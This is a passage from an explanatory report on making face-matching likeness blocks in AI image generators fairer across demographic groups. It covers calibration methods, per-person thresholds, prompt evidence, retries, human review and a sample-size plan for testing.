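Salvador and colleagues' FairCal method adjusts for differences between faces without using demographic labels. It sorts the embeddings of a set of photographs into 100 clusters of similar faces. Within each cluster, it uses pairs already known to show the same person or different people to estimate how likely a match is at each similarity score. For a new pair, it looks up the probability for each face's cluster and takes a weighted average if the clusters differ. The system then applies one threshold to the probability. A similarity score of 0.35 can therefore be stronger evidence of a match in a cluster where strangers rarely look alike than in one where they often do.

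FairCal considerably improved the results of an older recogniser, FaceNet. At an FMR of 0.1%, it raised correct matches from 18.4% to 23.6% of mated pairs. At an overall FMR of 1%, it reduced the average gap between a group's FMR and the overall FMR from 0.68 to 0.28 percentage points. The more accurate ArcFace, tested on other photographs, improved very little. Its correct matches rose from 86.27% to 86.28%, and its average gap fell from 0.72 to 0.63 points.

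Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, replace the clusters with a continuous correction based on the score and the midpoint between the two embeddings. They also check for "levelling down", which means making groups more equal by worsening results for the better-served ones. Their simplest version ranked pairs more accurately for every group in five of nine combinations of recogniser and test set, compared with three for FairCal. On one small test set, a more flexible version reduced correct matches from 88.7% to 47.0%.

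One of their side experiments suggests checking face alignment before turning to calibration. Calibration raised ArcFace's accuracy on one set of embeddings from 81.7% to 84.7%, while regenerating the embeddings from properly aligned faces raised it to 98.8%.

DenseFace, by Bultygov and colleagues, compares each face's embedding with those of 54,000 reference people, balanced by race and sex, and lowers the match score if it has many close neighbours. Their strongest recogniser falsely matched African faces 6.7 times as often as Caucasian faces before this adjustment and 1.7 times as often after it. The ratio fell from 5.4 to 1.4 for Indian faces and from 4.8 to 1.2 for Asian faces. The average share of correct matches at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 stayed at 99.59%.

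The result depends on how many neighbours the method counts. Bultygov and colleagues used 128. In tests on two other recognisers, counting only 10 reduced the other groups' false match rates to between 1% and 3% of the Caucasian rate, while counting 1,024 left them at three to five times that rate. A company would have to tune this number on its own pictures.

Those experiments used photographs, but *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested eight recognisers on images of 4,991 invented people from 18 ancestry groups. False match rates were similar across groups on passport-style pictures but differed widely on simulated surveillance footage, where South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate and European faces had almost no false matches.

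One of the corrections that Geradts tried compares each picture with 600 faces of mixed origin and takes its 100 highest scores. If their average is *μ* and their standard deviation is *σ*, a score *s* becomes

*s*′ = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*.

A face that resembles many people has a high *μ*, so it needs a higher original score to match. On simulated video, this correction cut the ratio between the highest and lowest groups' false match rates from 33 to 12 and misses from 53% to 30%, but it didn't narrow the gap between women and men. On real surveillance photographs, applying a calibration learned from synthetic pictures to the corrected scores made 4% to 7% of impostor pairs look more like matches than non-matches. A company would therefore need to recalibrate after adding such a correction. Geradts also compared invented faces with other invented faces, whereas a likeness block compares them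 with photographs of protected people.

### A threshold for each protected person

Some wrong blocks come from a few reference photographs that resemble many strangers. Such photographs are known as "lambs". *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) argues that whether a photograph is a lamb depends on the system's calibration. A company would therefore have to look for its lambs again after changing its matcher.

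An image service could compare its gallery of protected people with a large number of invented faces from its own generator, then give each person a threshold that only a fixed share of those faces reach. With 1,000 protected people and a share of 1 in 100,000 for each, at most about 1% of innocent pictures would be wrongly blocked. *Data-specific Adaptive Threshold for Face Recognition and Authentication* (2018) describes a related system for ordinary face recognition, which assigns each face a threshold at enrolment and adjusts the thresholds of the faces already enrolled.

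Sometimes the company only needs a better reference photograph, as Rite Aid probably did for the picture that produced over 1,000 alerts. If the person's face really is close to the one the generator usually draws, raising the threshold for her alone reduces her protection without changing anyone else's.

Individual thresholds need no group labels, but they can still have unequal effects. If a generator draws elderly Nigerian women with little variety, a protected woman who resembles the typical face it produces would get a high threshold. This would reduce wrong blocks for users, but the system would miss more images of her.

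### Better matchers and more balanced training data

A more accurate matcher can reduce both kinds of error at once. After the laboratory's findings, the British government bought a replacement for the police algorithm and said the new one had "no statistically significant" bias. That claim is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the test, because a small test may contain too few errors to reveal even a large difference between groups.

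Accuracy and equality don't always improve together. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that demographic gaps persisted in NIST's latest results even as the leading algorithms changed. Of the recognisers Geradts tested, the newest was the most accurate on edited scenes and surveillance stills, but on video it had the largest group differences in how far its scores overstated or understated a match.

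Researchers have also tried balancing the training data. *SynthFaces* (2026) trained a recogniser on synthetic faces balanced by demographic group. Across five tests, the highest miss rate for any racial group averaged 1.10 times the lowest, compared with 1.53 times for a recogniser trained on Vec2Face, another synthetic collection. The SynthFaces recogniser was less accurate overall. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) balanced the data using continuous ethnicity labels instead of fixed categories, and reported improvements on two measures of bias with several recognisers.

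The amount of training data may matter more than its racial balance. Bultygov and colleagues list nine recognisers trained on a balanced collection, with average accuracies of 94.7% to 96.8% across four racial groups. Four trained on much larger, unbalanced collections reached 97.6% to 98.9%, with similar or smaller differences in accuracy between groups. But at a single threshold, these four falsely matched people in the other groups about five to nine times as often as Caucasians, a gap that a developer who checked only accuracy would miss.

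### Using the prompt and uploads as evidence

A resemblance means more if the user asked for the person. The system can combine the likelihood ratio, which is the usual name for the strength of evidence in the expected-cost rule, with what the prompt suggests:

odds after comparison = odds before comparison × likelihood ratio.

Suppose half of the pictures from prompts naming an actress show her, but only 1 in 10,000 from prompts naming nobody does. If a miss and a wrong block do equal harm, the expected-cost rule requires a likelihood ratio of 1 when the prompt names her and 9,999 when it names nobody. With group A's scores from the example above, these ratios correspond to thresholds of about 0.21 and 0.33.

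The FMR is about 1 in 740 at the lower threshold and 1 in 800,000 at the higher one. A rate of 1 in 740 would be far too high for a search of the whole gallery, but the system applies the lower threshold only to the named actress. It applies the higher threshold to everyone else in the gallery, so resemblance alone rarely triggers a block.

An uploaded photograph can provide similar evidence, since a user who uploads a picture of the actress probably wants her in the result. But if Barbara Reynolds uploaded her own photograph and it matched Jacqueline Onassis, the system would lower its threshold for one of the users most at risk of a wrong block.

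Users could also exploit the higher threshold by describing the actress without naming her. In the example, misses rise from 0.2% at the lower threshold to 4.5% at the higher one. A company might accept the higher miss rate for ordinary portraits but keep the lower threshold for sexual images, whatever the prompt.

Using the prompt reduces wrong blocks but may not make them equal across groups. Geradts found that a single conversion from scores to likelihood ratios overstated the evidence for South Asian and African faces and understated it for European ones. The most overstated and most understated groups differed about fivefold. A rule based on such ratios would still block invented faces from some groups too readily.

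### Drawing a different face

A system that finds an accidental match could discard the picture and draw another face. The user would get a portrait instead of a refusal, and no one would lose protection if the new face were clearly different.

Trying again with the same description may not change the face enough to avoid another block. Geradts generated "twins" by keeping the description and changing the random seed, the number that starts image generation. The recognisers matched 47% to 66% of these pairs in passport-style pictures. A twin of the first face may not also match the actress, but if each retry had a 47% to 66% chance of another block, three retries would still leave 10% to 29% of blocked users without a picture.

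Retries may also work less well for some groups. When Geradts generated faces with Z-Image-Turbo, 70% of the West African faces had to be removed because they were too similar to others, compared with 26% of the Northern European faces. These faces came from different descriptions, so even changing the wording might not produce a face that is different enough.

The system could instead draw several faces and choose the one least similar to anyone in the gallery. This takes more computing and may spoil a series in which a character has to look the same each time. It also creates a loophole for a user who wants a picture of the actress, because the system could keep drawing until one scores just below the threshold and gets past the block. The system should release a replacement only if it scores well below the threshold, and shouldn't retry when the prompt names a protected person.

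### Human review and appeals

People can catch some of a matcher's mistakes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge pairs of good-quality photographs. To choose the pairs, the researchers ran four commercial algorithms on photographs of 2,087 people, which gave about 9 million comparisons. For each algorithm, they took the three highest-scoring pairs showing different people in each of three score bands, bounded by the thresholds for false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They added three pairs showing the same person that scored above the strictest threshold.

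Each volunteer saw the 12 pairs for one algorithm, without being shown the algorithm's decisions, and rated them on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Volunteers wrongly judged impostor pairs to be the same person 8.5% of the time in the lowest band and 21% in the highest. A stricter threshold leaves fewer false matches, but people find the remaining ones harder to spot. In the highest band, the volunteers' error rates varied nearly twofold between algorithms, although the algorithms had similar accuracy.

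The volunteers recognised only 67% of the mated pairs. In the earlier example of a million pictures, the system made 9,500 correct blocks and 9,900 wrong ones. If reviewers performed as the volunteers did in the highest band, they would clear about 7,800 of the wrong blocks but also release about 3,100 real depictions. Reviewers might do better with celebrities, because people recognise familiar faces more easily. The study also used especially difficult pairs, so the average case may be easier.

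Most volunteers finished within ten minutes, which works out to at most 50 seconds per pair. At 50 seconds each, reviewing all 19,400 blocks would take about 270 hours, or 34 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing all one million pictures would take more than 1,700 shifts, and users would have to wait for their results.

Human reviewers can also introduce group differences. In a small experiment by Robinson and colleagues, 120 white and Chinese participants judged pairs of lookalikes, and each group of participants was most accurate on faces of its own race and sex.

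Appeals take less reviewer time, because users can skip them for pictures they don't care about. They are most useful to people whose own faces or recurring characters keep matching. Reviewers could approve the face for later pictures, but that approval must not let the user generate the protected person. Some users give up without appealing, so a low number of appeals from one group doesn't show that it has few wrong blocks. User appeals also don't reveal missed depictions, so protected people need another way to report them.

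### A test that a company could run

A company needs to test the whole system on its own generated pictures to find out whether any of these changes works. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) sets out how to measure differences between demographic groups in biometric systems. It requires testers to write a plan that specifies the groups, the error measures, the size of difference they want to detect and the reasons for their sample size. They must also report how the test differs from actual use.

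The standard advises against inferring a person's group from the face image itself, which is difficult to avoid with invented faces. A reasonable adaptation would be to record the group requested in the prompt, ask a varied panel of viewers to classify the face separately, and report results under both labels. The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Fix the versions of the generator, matcher, gallery and thresholds, so that they don't change during the test.
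2. Generate equal numbers of invented people for each combination of ancestry, sex and age, using prompts that name nobody. Run every picture against the real gallery and count the wrong blocks.
3. Test lookalikes separately, with prompts that describe protected people without naming them and with photographs of consenting real lookalikes. Viewers should judge which pictures look like the protected person. With 400 independent pairs, the company could measure a match rate near 17% to within about four percentage points.
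4. Generate pictures of consenting protected people from every group, in photographic and artistic styles. Count the recognisable depictions that the system misses, including those in which it finds no face.
5. Repeat the test with the proposed remedy and compare both error rates for each group.

Rare errors require large samples. The table gives approximate numbers for a wrong-block rate near 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

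| Aim | Independent innocent pictures per group |
|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, if no wrong blocks occur | 30,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within about 50% | 154,000 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's rate is twice another's | 235,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within about 20% | 960,000 |

With the 50 groups in NIST's tables, the twofold comparison would take almost 12 million pictures. A company can generate that many but may prefer to start with fewer groups. Misses are usually more common than wrong blocks, so measuring them takes fewer pictures. About 1,800 independent depictions per group would be enough to measure a 5% miss rate to within one percentage point.

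These numbers don't hold if many pictures show nearly the same face. A hundred pictures of one invented character may all match the same senator, or none of them may. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, warn that researchers often overlook such dependence and the difficulty of measuring low error rates. The company could draw one picture per description or calculate its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole descriptions, much as Geradts resampled whole people. Resampling fails if a group has no errors, because every resample gives a rate of zero. The company should report an upper limit for that group, as in the first row of the table.

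The report should give each group's wrong-block and miss rates with their intervals, alongside the summary measures NIST uses. ISO lists the standard as due for revision, and *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists the project's start date as January 2025. The current edition doesn't specify an acceptable difference between groups but allows regulators and buyers to set one. A company that hasn't been given such a limit should choose its own limits before seeing the results, including maximum wrong-block and miss rates for any group.
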